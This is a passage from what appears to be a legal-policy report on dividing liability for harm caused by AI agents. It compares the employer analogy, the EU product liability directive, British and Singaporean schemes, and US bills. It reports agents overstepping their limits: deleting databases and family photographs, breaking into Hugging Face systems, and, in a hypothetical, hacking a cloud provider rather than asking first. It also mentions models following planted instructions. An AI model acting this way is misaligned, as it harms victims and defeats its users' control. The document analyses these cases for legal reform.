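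The experiment also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, so it can't show which of them jurors would blame for what the agent did. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two businesses can settle their shares by contract. That works tolerably well between Anthropic and Cursor, but it doesn't help a victim outside the contract if the jury blames only the deployer and the deployer is a start-up with no money. Treating the two as one also affects who meets the threshold for joint liability. Under a 51% rule, one company with 55% of the fault would be jointly liable, but if a jury split that fault into 30% for a model developer and 25% for a scaffold maker, neither would be.

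Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could slow smaller AI companies, but expect the extra spending on safety to outweigh this drawback. As in the landfill example, this may not hold for companies that one judgment would bankrupt.

### Treating the agent like an employee

If the problem is that jurors move the agent's share to the wrong party, the law could specify who bears it. Employers already bear their employees' fault. Under section 13 of the *Restatement* volume on apportionment, someone legally responsible for another person's wrongdoing is "liable for the entire share of comparative responsibility assigned to the other". The jury assigns the employee a percentage, and the court makes the employer pay it, even if the employer was careful.

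*Spencer, K. v. Johnson C* (Panella, 2021), a Pennsylvania case, shows how much this can change. A labor union gave an employee, Tina Johnson, a car for her work. Her husband, who was drunk and had no valid license, drove it into a pedestrian, Keith Spencer. The jury assigned 36% of the fault to the husband, 19% to Johnson and 45% to the union, and set the damages at almost $13 million. The trial judge held the union liable for only its 45%, about $5.8 million. On appeal, the court added Johnson's share to the union's (Marshall Dennehey, 2021). The total of 64% passed Pennsylvania's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, so Spencer could seek the whole award from the union.

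If this approach were applied to AI, the agent would stay on the verdict form, and the court would add its percentage to the deployer's. The manuscript case would always end as in the first row of the table, because jurors would have no leftover points to move and the victim's share would stay at 10%. In the wholesaler example, a jury could not defeat the whole claim by adding the agent's 40 points to the victim's 12. The larger share could also put the deployer over a threshold for joint liability, as happened to the union.

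Nguyen and colleagues discuss this approach without endorsing it. They note that it would stop a company from escaping liability by replacing its staff with agents. That argument is strong when a business uses an agent for its own work, such as answering its customers. It is weaker when a company sells an agent to millions of people and doesn't choose the agent's tasks, since an employer normally controls the job.

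The analogy also has a technical problem, because an AI agent can't legally do wrong. A legislature or court would have to invent a test, perhaps whether the same act would be careless if a human assistant did it. Deleting a neighbor's files on a guess clearly would be careless. The standard of care is harder to set for an assistant that reads thousands of files a minute and can't phone anyone.

Courts would also have to decide who the employer is. The restaurant owner gave GenAIZ its task and the password, so he looks at least as much like its employer as Z Inc. does. If the agent's share went to him, he would owe even more despite having little money, which is the outcome Nguyen and colleagues want to avoid.

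The choice matters even more when the user is also the victim. In *American Home Assurance Company v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (2005), a train destroyed an 82-ton turbine on a railroad crossing. The jury put 59% of the fault on the hauler moving the turbine. The company that had arranged the delivery was not careless, but it was liable for the hauler's fault because the work was inherently dangerous. The Supreme Court of Florida held that the hauler's share also reduced the company's own claim, so its insurer could recover only 41% of the loss. If a court treated PocketOS as the employer of the agent that deleted its database, the agent's fault would likewise reduce PocketOS's claim against everyone else. A statute that adopts the employer rule should therefore name the business that supplies the agent as the employer, and include a rule for users who run free software themselves.

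Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI system couldn't bear fault, but didn't tell them what to do with its share. As a simpler first step, a judge could tell jurors to treat the agent's behavior as evidence of how carefully people had trained, limited and instructed it, and not to count that behavior against a victim who had no part in those choices. The experiment didn't test such an instruction, but one more group of participants would be enough to find out whether it stops jurors from assigning the agent's share to the victim.

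## European rules that pay the victim first and divide the bill afterwards

An American jury normally divides the fault before the victim collects anything, and the experiment with mock jurors showed how unreliable that division can be. Under European product liability law, each company responsible for a defective product owes the victim full compensation, and the companies settle their shares afterwards. From December 9, 2026, these rules will expressly cover software, including AI agents. But they protect only individuals, so they would not help most of the victims described so far.

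### Defects instead of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date from December 9 in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

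Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in the definition of a product. Under the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive), software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A victim doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can generally expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, instructions, foreseeable uses and ability to keep learning. A warning that an agent may delete things unexpectedly doesn't make a defective agent safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes, so a developer can't avoid liability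 simply by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular deletion.

An agent's mistake doesn't automatically prove a defect, since people may not expect an agent to be perfect. The later release of a better version doesn't automatically prove one either, so the improved results of newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation would not by themselves show that Mythos 5 was defective.

### Whom a consumer can sue

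Suppose Ona, a retired teacher in Vilnius, buys a newly released agent in 2027 to tidy her computer. A Dutch company built the scaffold and sells the agent under its own brand. The agent uses a model from an American developer and a file-search tool from a ten-person Estonian firm. Ona asks the agent to remove duplicate photographs, and it deletes twenty years of family pictures. A specialist recovers most of them for €6,000.

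The Dutch company is the easiest to sue. Under Article 8, the maker of the finished product is liable for defects in the components it included as well as in its own work. Ona can also sue the model developer or the Estonian firm if its component was defective and made the agent defective. Because the American developer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are liable too. An online store that merely sold the agent would be liable only if Ona couldn't identify a responsible company in the EU and the store failed to name one (or its own supplier) within a month of her asking.

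These rules expose the scaffold maker to more liability than the model developer. The Dutch company is liable even if the defect was in the model, which guessed which photographs were duplicates. If the problem was a missing approval step, the developer may owe nothing, because Article 11 excuses a component maker when the defect results from the design of the finished product. A court could also find both the model and the scaffold defective.

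A company can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Retraining a downloadable model so that it stops refusing dangerous commands would probably qualify. Connecting a general-purpose model to a file system probably wouldn't, because its developer expects customers to do that. The company that made the change can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product the change didn't affect. That would be hard to prove for a retrained model, since retraining can alter behavior in unexpected places.

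The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If Ona had installed a volunteer project's scaffold herself, she might have a claim only against the model developer. If the Dutch company had built its agent from the same scaffold, it would be liable for the scaffold's defects, but the volunteers still wouldn't be.

### What she has to prove

Ona must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, Article 9 requires the defendants to disclose relevant evidence on request, within limits that protect trade secrets. She could then obtain the agent's activity log and the developer's test results, the sort of evidence that only Anthropic had after the Irregular incidents.

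Under Article 10, the court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose evidence it should, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Deleting unique photographs as duplicates might also count as one, though the Dutch company could reply that Ona's request was ambiguous.

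When a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, Ona only has to show that it is likely, without explaining how the model works. The defendants can rebut all these presumptions. The lower standard of proof should help most in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. This lower standard may differ little from the American standard of more likely than not.

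Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Researchers discovered long ago that models sometimes follow planted instructions, so a model developer in a case like Cline's couldn't rely on this defense just because nobody yet knows how to prevent it completely. The developer would do better to argue that people can't reasonably expect perfect resistance, so an occasional failure isn't a defect.

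### Who repays whom

Suppose Ona ignored several offers of a free backup. Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation because of the victim's own fault, and the court cuts her €6,000 claim by 10%, to €5,400. Article 12 makes the companies' liability joint and several, as some American model bills would, so Ona can collect the full amount from the Dutch company. Article 15 stops the company from relying on a cap in its terms of service, so a clause like Cursor's would not protect it against her.

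Article 14 then lets the Dutch company seek repayment from the other liable companies, but leaves national law to decide how to divide the bill. Germany's existing product liability statute, for example, bases the shares mainly on how far each party caused the damage. Suppose all three companies are liable and a court assigns 40% each to the Dutch company and the model developer and 20% to the Estonian firm (invented figures).

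The Estonian firm might not have to repay anything. Under Article 12, a company that builds software into its product can't recover from the software's maker if the company waived that right by contract and the maker was a small enterprise when it released the software. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Linked companies count towards these limits, so a start-up owned by a large group doesn't qualify.

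| Situation | Dutch company bears | Model developer bears | Estonian firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, no waiver | €2,160 | €2,160 | €1,080 |
| Dutch company pays Ona and has waived its claim against the Estonian firm | €3,240 | €2,160 | €0 |
| Dutch company is insolvent, so the developer pays Ona | €0 | €4,320 | €1,080 |

Ona receives €5,400 in every row. Under American several liability, she would collect only €3,240 if the Dutch company were insolvent. The last row assumes that, under national law, the developer that paid bears the insolvent company's share.

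The last row also shows a gap in the protection for small suppliers. The waiver covers only claims by the company that built the tool into its product. The American developer never promised the Estonian firm anything, so it can apparently still demand €1,080 from the firm. The firm's protection therefore depends partly on whom the victim sues.

If an outsider had hijacked the agent, Ona would still be entitled to €5,400, provided the agent was defective. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the companies' liability, and the recitals mention someone exploiting a security flaw. Victims in *Veazey* and *Merrill Crossings* got a similar result, but only after a dispute over whether jurors could assign fault to the criminal. Article 13 also covers careless third parties, so if a neighbor's agent had deleted the photographs because the neighbor's prompt was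 vague, the companies would still owe Ona the same amount.

### National laws

Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law, and many look likely to be late. By Reed Smith's count, three had finished by about August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), and twelve more had draft laws, with those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known progress. Austria finished consulting on its draft on November 12 but had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026). CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, while the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

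Delay matters because a directive generally doesn't impose duties on private companies until a state passes its own law. Ona lives in Lithuania, whose law takes effect on December 9. A consumer in a state without such a law might have to sue under the old rules, which don't clearly cover software. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can, and the consumer might have a claim against the state for passing its law late.

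The national versions will also differ somewhat. Finland excludes the defense for undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than the directive's "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect or causation. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this, because states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient.

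### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons, or those who have taken over their claims, such as insurers, can seek compensation. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. The rules on professional use differ between property and data. If Ona had used her laptop for both private tutoring and family photographs, damage to the laptop would be covered, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for work. But the recitals exclude data used even partly for work. The EU's stated reason for excluding such data is the risk of too many lawsuits.

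Besides affecting her share of fault, a backup that let Ona restore her pictures for free would leave her with no financial loss to claim. The directive also doesn't compensate data leaks or purely financial losses by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers with the losses its AI agent causes. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

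The table treats each case as if it had happened in the EU with a newly released product.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ona's family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective | Private data |
| Death and injury in a crash like the one in *Benavides* | Yes, if the car was defective | Personal injury |
| A freelance designer's client files | No | Data used for work |
| PocketOS's database | No | The victim is a company |
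| Hugging Face's cost of responding to the breach | No | The victim is a company, and the agents were still in testing |
| Heyneman's sponsorship deal | No | Purely financial loss |

Companies must rely on contracts and on each country's law of fault, which varies considerably. France's civil code makes people liable for damage caused by their fault, and that damage can include purely financial loss. Germany's general negligence provision protects listed interests such as property, so a company that lost only revenue would usually need another basis for its claim.

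The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped companies with such claims. Victims, including businesses, would still have had to prove fault, but they would have gained access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The directive would not have set each defendant's share of the liability. The presumption might have helped Hugging Face, but PocketOS's larger problem would still have been its contracts.

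The European Parliament debated the withdrawal on October 22. Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules back, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari thought the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems but doesn't compensate victims, so it isn't much of a substitute for liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law to cover testing and development. That would fill the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, since a manufacturer can avoid liability under the product directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

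### An insurer that pays first

Under the directive, Ona doesn't have to wait for the companies to agree on their shares, but she still has to prove a defect. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 doesn't require victims to prove that the software was defective or the driver careless. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

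The Act deals with careless users through specific exceptions. Victims' negligence reduces their compensation. A person gets nothing if their negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time was the sole cause of the accident. An insurer can also refuse to compensate an owner who caused the accident by not installing a safety-critical update. It must still pay an injured stranger, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

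Cars suit this scheme because drivers already have to insure them and a license plate usually leads to the insurer. Agents don't generally have to be insured, and they have no equivalent of a license plate. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward. Car crashes also tend to happen one at a time, whereas one faulty update could make thousands of agents delete files on the same night, which is much harder to insure.

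Paying the victim first also does not ensure that the responsible company pays in the end. A British insurer that blames a car's software must prove its claim against the manufacturer, and British product liability law still follows the 1985 model. If the insurer fails, drivers pay through higher premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the software.

### Singapore's discussion of strict liability

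IMDA, a Singapore government body, convened a group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group considered a broader scheme for agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes the discussion without recommending a policy.

The group considered a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her agent to book a popular class at midnight. She has also told it to ask before any high-impact action. The document with her payment details is offline because her cloud provider is doing maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks into the provider. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

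If everyone involved took reasonable care, negligence law would compensate nobody. The European directive would not help either, because the provider is a company and the other customers suffered a data leak and financial losses, which it does not cover. European data protection law might give those customers a claim.

The group discussed making the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer strictly liable together. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would divide the cost later according to factors such as control. To avoid a long wait, the law could also choose one of them to pay first, based on its wealth or closeness to the harm, though the paper acknowledges that this choice would be complex. Supporters thought the scheme would spare victims a technical dispute about training, design and deployment, and encourage companies to build better safeguards.

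Others worried that liability would be open-ended, because an agent's mistake, unlike a kettle's defect, can spread through many connected systems. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. In Alice's case, a one-step limit would have the odd result that the cloud provider could recover its losses but the individuals whose documents it stored could not. The EU's approach seems better for individuals because it limits the kinds of loss it covers and doesn't cap the total, but it can still produce very large bills. If a bad update cost 100,000 customers €6,000 each, the company would owe €600 million.

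### Who still has a reason to take care

Some members of the Singapore group also warned of moral hazard, including the risk that users would become careless if someone else bore the loss. The European directive limits this risk fairly well, because it lets courts reduce the compensation of careless victims, and a user who harms a stranger can still be liable under national fault law.

The other fear was that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. It does after an accident, but a careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay less often. The objection is stronger when companies split every loss in fixed shares, because each company then saves only its own share of the losses its precaution prevents, which may be less than the precaution costs.

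The rule for repayment could solve this problem. If careless companies had to repay careful ones in full, a developer that was the only careless party would bear the whole loss, and so would take the precaution. When everyone had been careful, the companies would still have to compensate the victim, which would discourage deployments that aren't worth their risk. The directive leaves this choice to national law, so its effect on safety may vary more between countries than its effect on victims does.

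*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, argues that who bears the final cost matters because putting the whole burden on one party would make it responsible for matters it can neither see nor control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know what they want the AI for but may be unaware of the weaknesses. Requiring one company to pay the victim first is easier to justify if it can realistically recover the other parties' shares.

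When a loss is small, the company that pays the victim often can't recover the developer's share. The Dutch company would be unlikely to hire experts to examine an American model over €2,160, so it would probably pay Ona's whole claim itself. It would then have a strong reason to add an approval step, but the developer would have little reason to improve the model. If the same defect had harmed 100,000 customers, the developer's share would be large enough to justify a lawsuit, but the Dutch company might go bankrupt first. The customers could then claim against the developer, provided they could show that the model itself was defective.

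## American statutes and bills on sharing AI liability

The European directive specifies which companies a victim can sue and leaves the final split of liability among them to national law. American legislators have only begun to address either question. California and Colorado have passed short provisions that affect who pays for harm involving AI. The more ambitious proposals are federal bills, a discussion draft and two model bills, and none is known to have become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

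### What California and Colorado have enacted

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system did so autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

In the wholesaler's case, the developer therefore couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent deleted the orders by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the bookkeeper's prompt and the wholesaler's missing backup were mostly to blame. The wholesaler would still lose 20% of its damages for its own fault, and California's ordinary rules would make each defendant liable for all of the remaining $800,000.

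The argument that AB 316 bars may be hard to distinguish from those it permits. A developer that says "no test would have revealed this behavior" is offering evidence about foreseeability, but it describes much the same event as one that says "the agent decided to do it". A court could reasonably ask whether the developer really could not have known. AB 316 also gives jurors no instructions about the blame they feel the agent deserves, so they could still shift it to the victim or the user, as many of the mock jurors did.

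Under Colorado's SB 26-189, courts allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this applies only to claims under state antidiscrimination law about consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI Act.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to shortlist job applicants, and the agent rejects everyone over fifty. The developer should bear most of the fault if it had seen this tendency in its tests and not disclosed it, but the employer should if it had told the agent to look for "digital natives". Dividing the fault doesn't by itself settle who bears a bankrupt developer's share. In Colorado, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage, so that loss would fall on the rejected applicants.

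The wholesaler couldn't use the new provision because deleting orders isn't discrimination. In an ordinary Colorado negligence case, the wholesaler would collect $500,000 and bear the bookkeeper's unpaid share itself.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

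Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that on September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. A company that ignored these demands wouldn't owe a victim damages for that reason alone, but a claimant could cite the commitments as evidence of what due care requires.

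The administration has some support for relying on existing law. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

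But Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for all of these are still forming. Companies that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for any harm their AI still caused.

Gabriel Weil worries about acts by AI agents that would be crimes if a human committed them. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he said. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and an agent's conduct may not reflect what anyone at the company intended. Weil's statement is too broad for the Hugging Face breach, where a negligence claim looks possible, but it describes the problem with the hacking claims well.

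Proving fault may be easier than it seems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always have to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning works for an agent that deletes files it had no reason to touch. It works less well for the wholesaler's agent, which had an ambiguous instruction and permission to delete, because any of the developer, scaffold maker and user could have been careless. Lior thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may also deserve a share.

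Bessent's word "creators" doesn't settle this either, since a model developer and a scaffold maker both help create an agent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay. Relying on existing law means accepting each state's rules on insolvent defendants, which in many states would leave the wholesaler bearing half its loss.

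Congress might also override some of the state law that victims rely on. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, those could include AB 316.

### A deployer who stands in for the developer

The most detailed federal text is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on September 29, 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and is not known to have moved since.

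The bill gives a claimant four ways to hold a developer liable: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. A claimant who alleges a defective design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a model, that could require the kind of comparison Anthropic made between Mythos 5 and its other models. But the bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause, which is close to Lior's point about the red light.

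A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. While the developer is in court and can pay, the court must dismiss any other deployer that asks to be dismissed. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer. The deployer may then seek indemnity from the developer, including its legal costs, but that right is worth little if the developer cannot pay or be reached.

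In the earlier Florida example, an accounting firm's client had to bear the 60% share of two absent suppliers. Under the AI LEAD Act, the firm could instead owe the client the full damages if the client proved that the absent suppliers would have been liable.

The definition of a deployer seems too broad for such a rule. It includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so Bird could have been held liable in place of an unreachable developer after his agent removed a stranger from the waitlist. Under the bill, the deployer "may" be liable, which gives courts some room to spare ordinary users. The bill would be clearer if it limited the rule to businesses that supply agents to others.

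The bill is also ambiguous about cases in which both the developer and the deployer are liable. Each can be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which could mean either joint and several liability or several liability. If the two companies had each caused half of an $800,000 loss and one was bankrupt, the victim could collect $800,000 from the other under joint and several liability, but only $400,000 under several liability. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the words about a portion, so they probably meant joint and several liability.

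A scaffold maker that designs its own agent may count as a second developer, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system. The bill has no rule for dividing a loss between two developers and doesn't mention the victim's own fault. It displaces state law only where the two conflict, so a court might borrow the state's comparative negligence rule. A claimant could argue, though, that Congress chose not to include one.

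The bill counts financial injury as harm, which avoids the economic loss rule, and makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, which would threaten a cap like Cursor's $100. However, only individuals and government lawyers can sue under it, so PocketOS could not, even though the heading of the bill's main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". PocketOS might be able to challenge Cursor's cap in a state-law claim, but it would then face the economic loss rule again. Railway's cap would probably still be enforceable, since a database host isn't an AI system.

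### Hacking by agents

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes only plans to introduce it. Congress is not known to have voted on it.

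*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of a US Senate bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

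The test for developers is close to negligence, although Hawley had talked the day before about making companies liable for "reckless" design. The difference matters a great deal for criminal charges. Murphy said executives could go to prison, and "should have known" is a low standard for imprisoning someone.

The bill's civil part fits the Hugging Face breach better than current law does. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it knew that they could. The parties would then argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the plaintiff would not have to prove that OpenAI or its agents intended the break-in. The current statute prohibits civil claims over negligently designed software, so the bill would also have to change or work around that prohibition.

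The wholesaler would probably recover nothing under this bill, because the bookkeeper had permission to delete records, and an agent that misuses permission by mistake hasn't clearly hacked anyone. As 葉 describes them, the announced terms set a test for each party's liability but don't divide a loss between an operator and a developer who both fail their tests.

LaCasse reports that Ohm made a wider proposal at the September hearing, which would let consumers sue both developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injury or death. The proposal would help patients if an agent shut down a hospital, but not a business that lost only data.

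### Developers who took reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments and has no formal status in Congress. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc says it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

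This would fill the gap Calo described, since the wholesaler could recover from the developer even if everyone had been careful. The final text, and any state rules it left in place, would determine how much of the cost the developer could pass on to a scaffold maker or a user.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July. It argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses. No state is known to have enacted either bill.

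The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model causes harm, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause would be jointly and severally liable. A defendant that paid damages could seek contribution from the others based on each party's causal share. Courts would consider how much each party contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm.

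Joint liability in the bill seems to have its ordinary meaning, under which a party may have to pay more than its own share, because the right to contribution would otherwise have little purpose. However, the bill makes each party liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, which could be read as limiting the amount it owes, as in the AI LEAD Act.

Like AB 316, it would stop defendants from using the model's autonomy as a defense. It would also require developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and let a court draw an adverse inference if a developer doesn't produce these records. Developers could not demand indemnity from scaffold makers, and customers' waivers would be void. The bill has no provision on the victim's own fault, so courts would presumably follow their state's product liability law, which usually reduces the award when the victim is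 partly at fault.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* goes further, but only for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over a year. The bill declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous instead of leaving that decision to courts, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. Courts traditionally consider an activity's value to the community before applying that label, which is probably why Calo doubts that they would apply it to AI.

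Frontier developers would be jointly and severally liable for such a disaster and would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to it. Scaffold makers, users and other independent companies would be exempt from this liability, though victims could still sue them under other laws. One wholesaler's $1,000,000 loss is far below the threshold. A faulty update that cost more than a thousand wholesalers $1,000,000 each might reach it if a court treated deleted records as property.

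### A shield for developers who disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025, and it is not known to have advanced. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025) reports that the bill would keep professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers liable for errors in their work but protect developers that disclosed how their systems work. It would not protect reckless developers. PYMNTS adds that the protection covers use by licensed professionals and would override state liability law.

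The approach makes some sense when a professional can check the output. A structural engineer should notice if a model suggests a beam that is far too thin. The engineer also usually has insurance, and the victim knows whom to sue. The approach makes much less sense when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, because the professional may have had no chance to stop it, even after reading a full description of the model.

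The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers three approaches, named in its title as the stick, the carrot and the net, and recommends more research on combining them. A legislature could, for example, combine a shield like Lummis's with ordinary liability. The shield would protect a developer from claims about risks it had clearly disclosed to a professional, but not from a claim by a stranger, who never saw the disclosure and couldn't have acted on it.

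### The wholesaler's case under each text

The table applies each text to the wholesaler's $1,000,000 loss. As before, the invented shares are 25% each for the developer and the scaffold maker, 30% for the user and 20% for the wholesaler. The developer can pay the whole award, the scaffold maker can pay its own share, and the user can't pay anything. The wholesaler is a sole proprietor, so the AI LEAD Act applies. For the RISE Act, the state has several liability and the user is a licensed accountant, since bookkeepers generally don't need a license.

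| Text | Who pays first | Who bears the user's unpaid share | Does the wholesaler's fault count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Any solvent defendant, most likely the developer | The solvent defendants, under California's existing rules | Yes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Does not apply; each defendant pays its own share under ordinary state law | The wholesaler | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and perhaps the scaffold maker as a second developer | Probably the developer | The bill is silent |
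| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably nobody, because the agent had permission to delete | The bill would not apply | The bill would not apply |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer, even if it was careful | Depends on the final text and state law | Depends on the final text and state law |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Any solvent defendant, if the model was defective | The solvent companies | Probably, under state law |
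| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Nobody, because the loss is too small | The bill would not apply | The bill would not apply |
| RISE Act | The scaffold maker | The wholesaler | Yes |

Under AB 316 and the institute's product bill, the wholesaler can collect $800,000 from the developer, which can then seek contribution from the scaffold maker. Under the AI LEAD Act, the user would owe nothing, because a vague prompt is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. If the court also ignored the wholesaler's fault, the developer could owe the full $1 million.

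The wholesaler would recover the least under the RISE Act. If the jury still assigned 25% of the fault to the shielded developer, the wholesaler would collect only the scaffold maker's $250,000, half of what it would receive without the shield. If the accountant were insured, the total would be $550,000.

### What developers and scaffold makers would do

AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't change how liability is divided, so its effect on safety is probably small. The CLAIM Act would give developers a stronger reason to take care. But if developers bore the entire loss, liability would give the scaffold maker no reason to add an approval step, even where that step was the cheapest way to prevent the accident.

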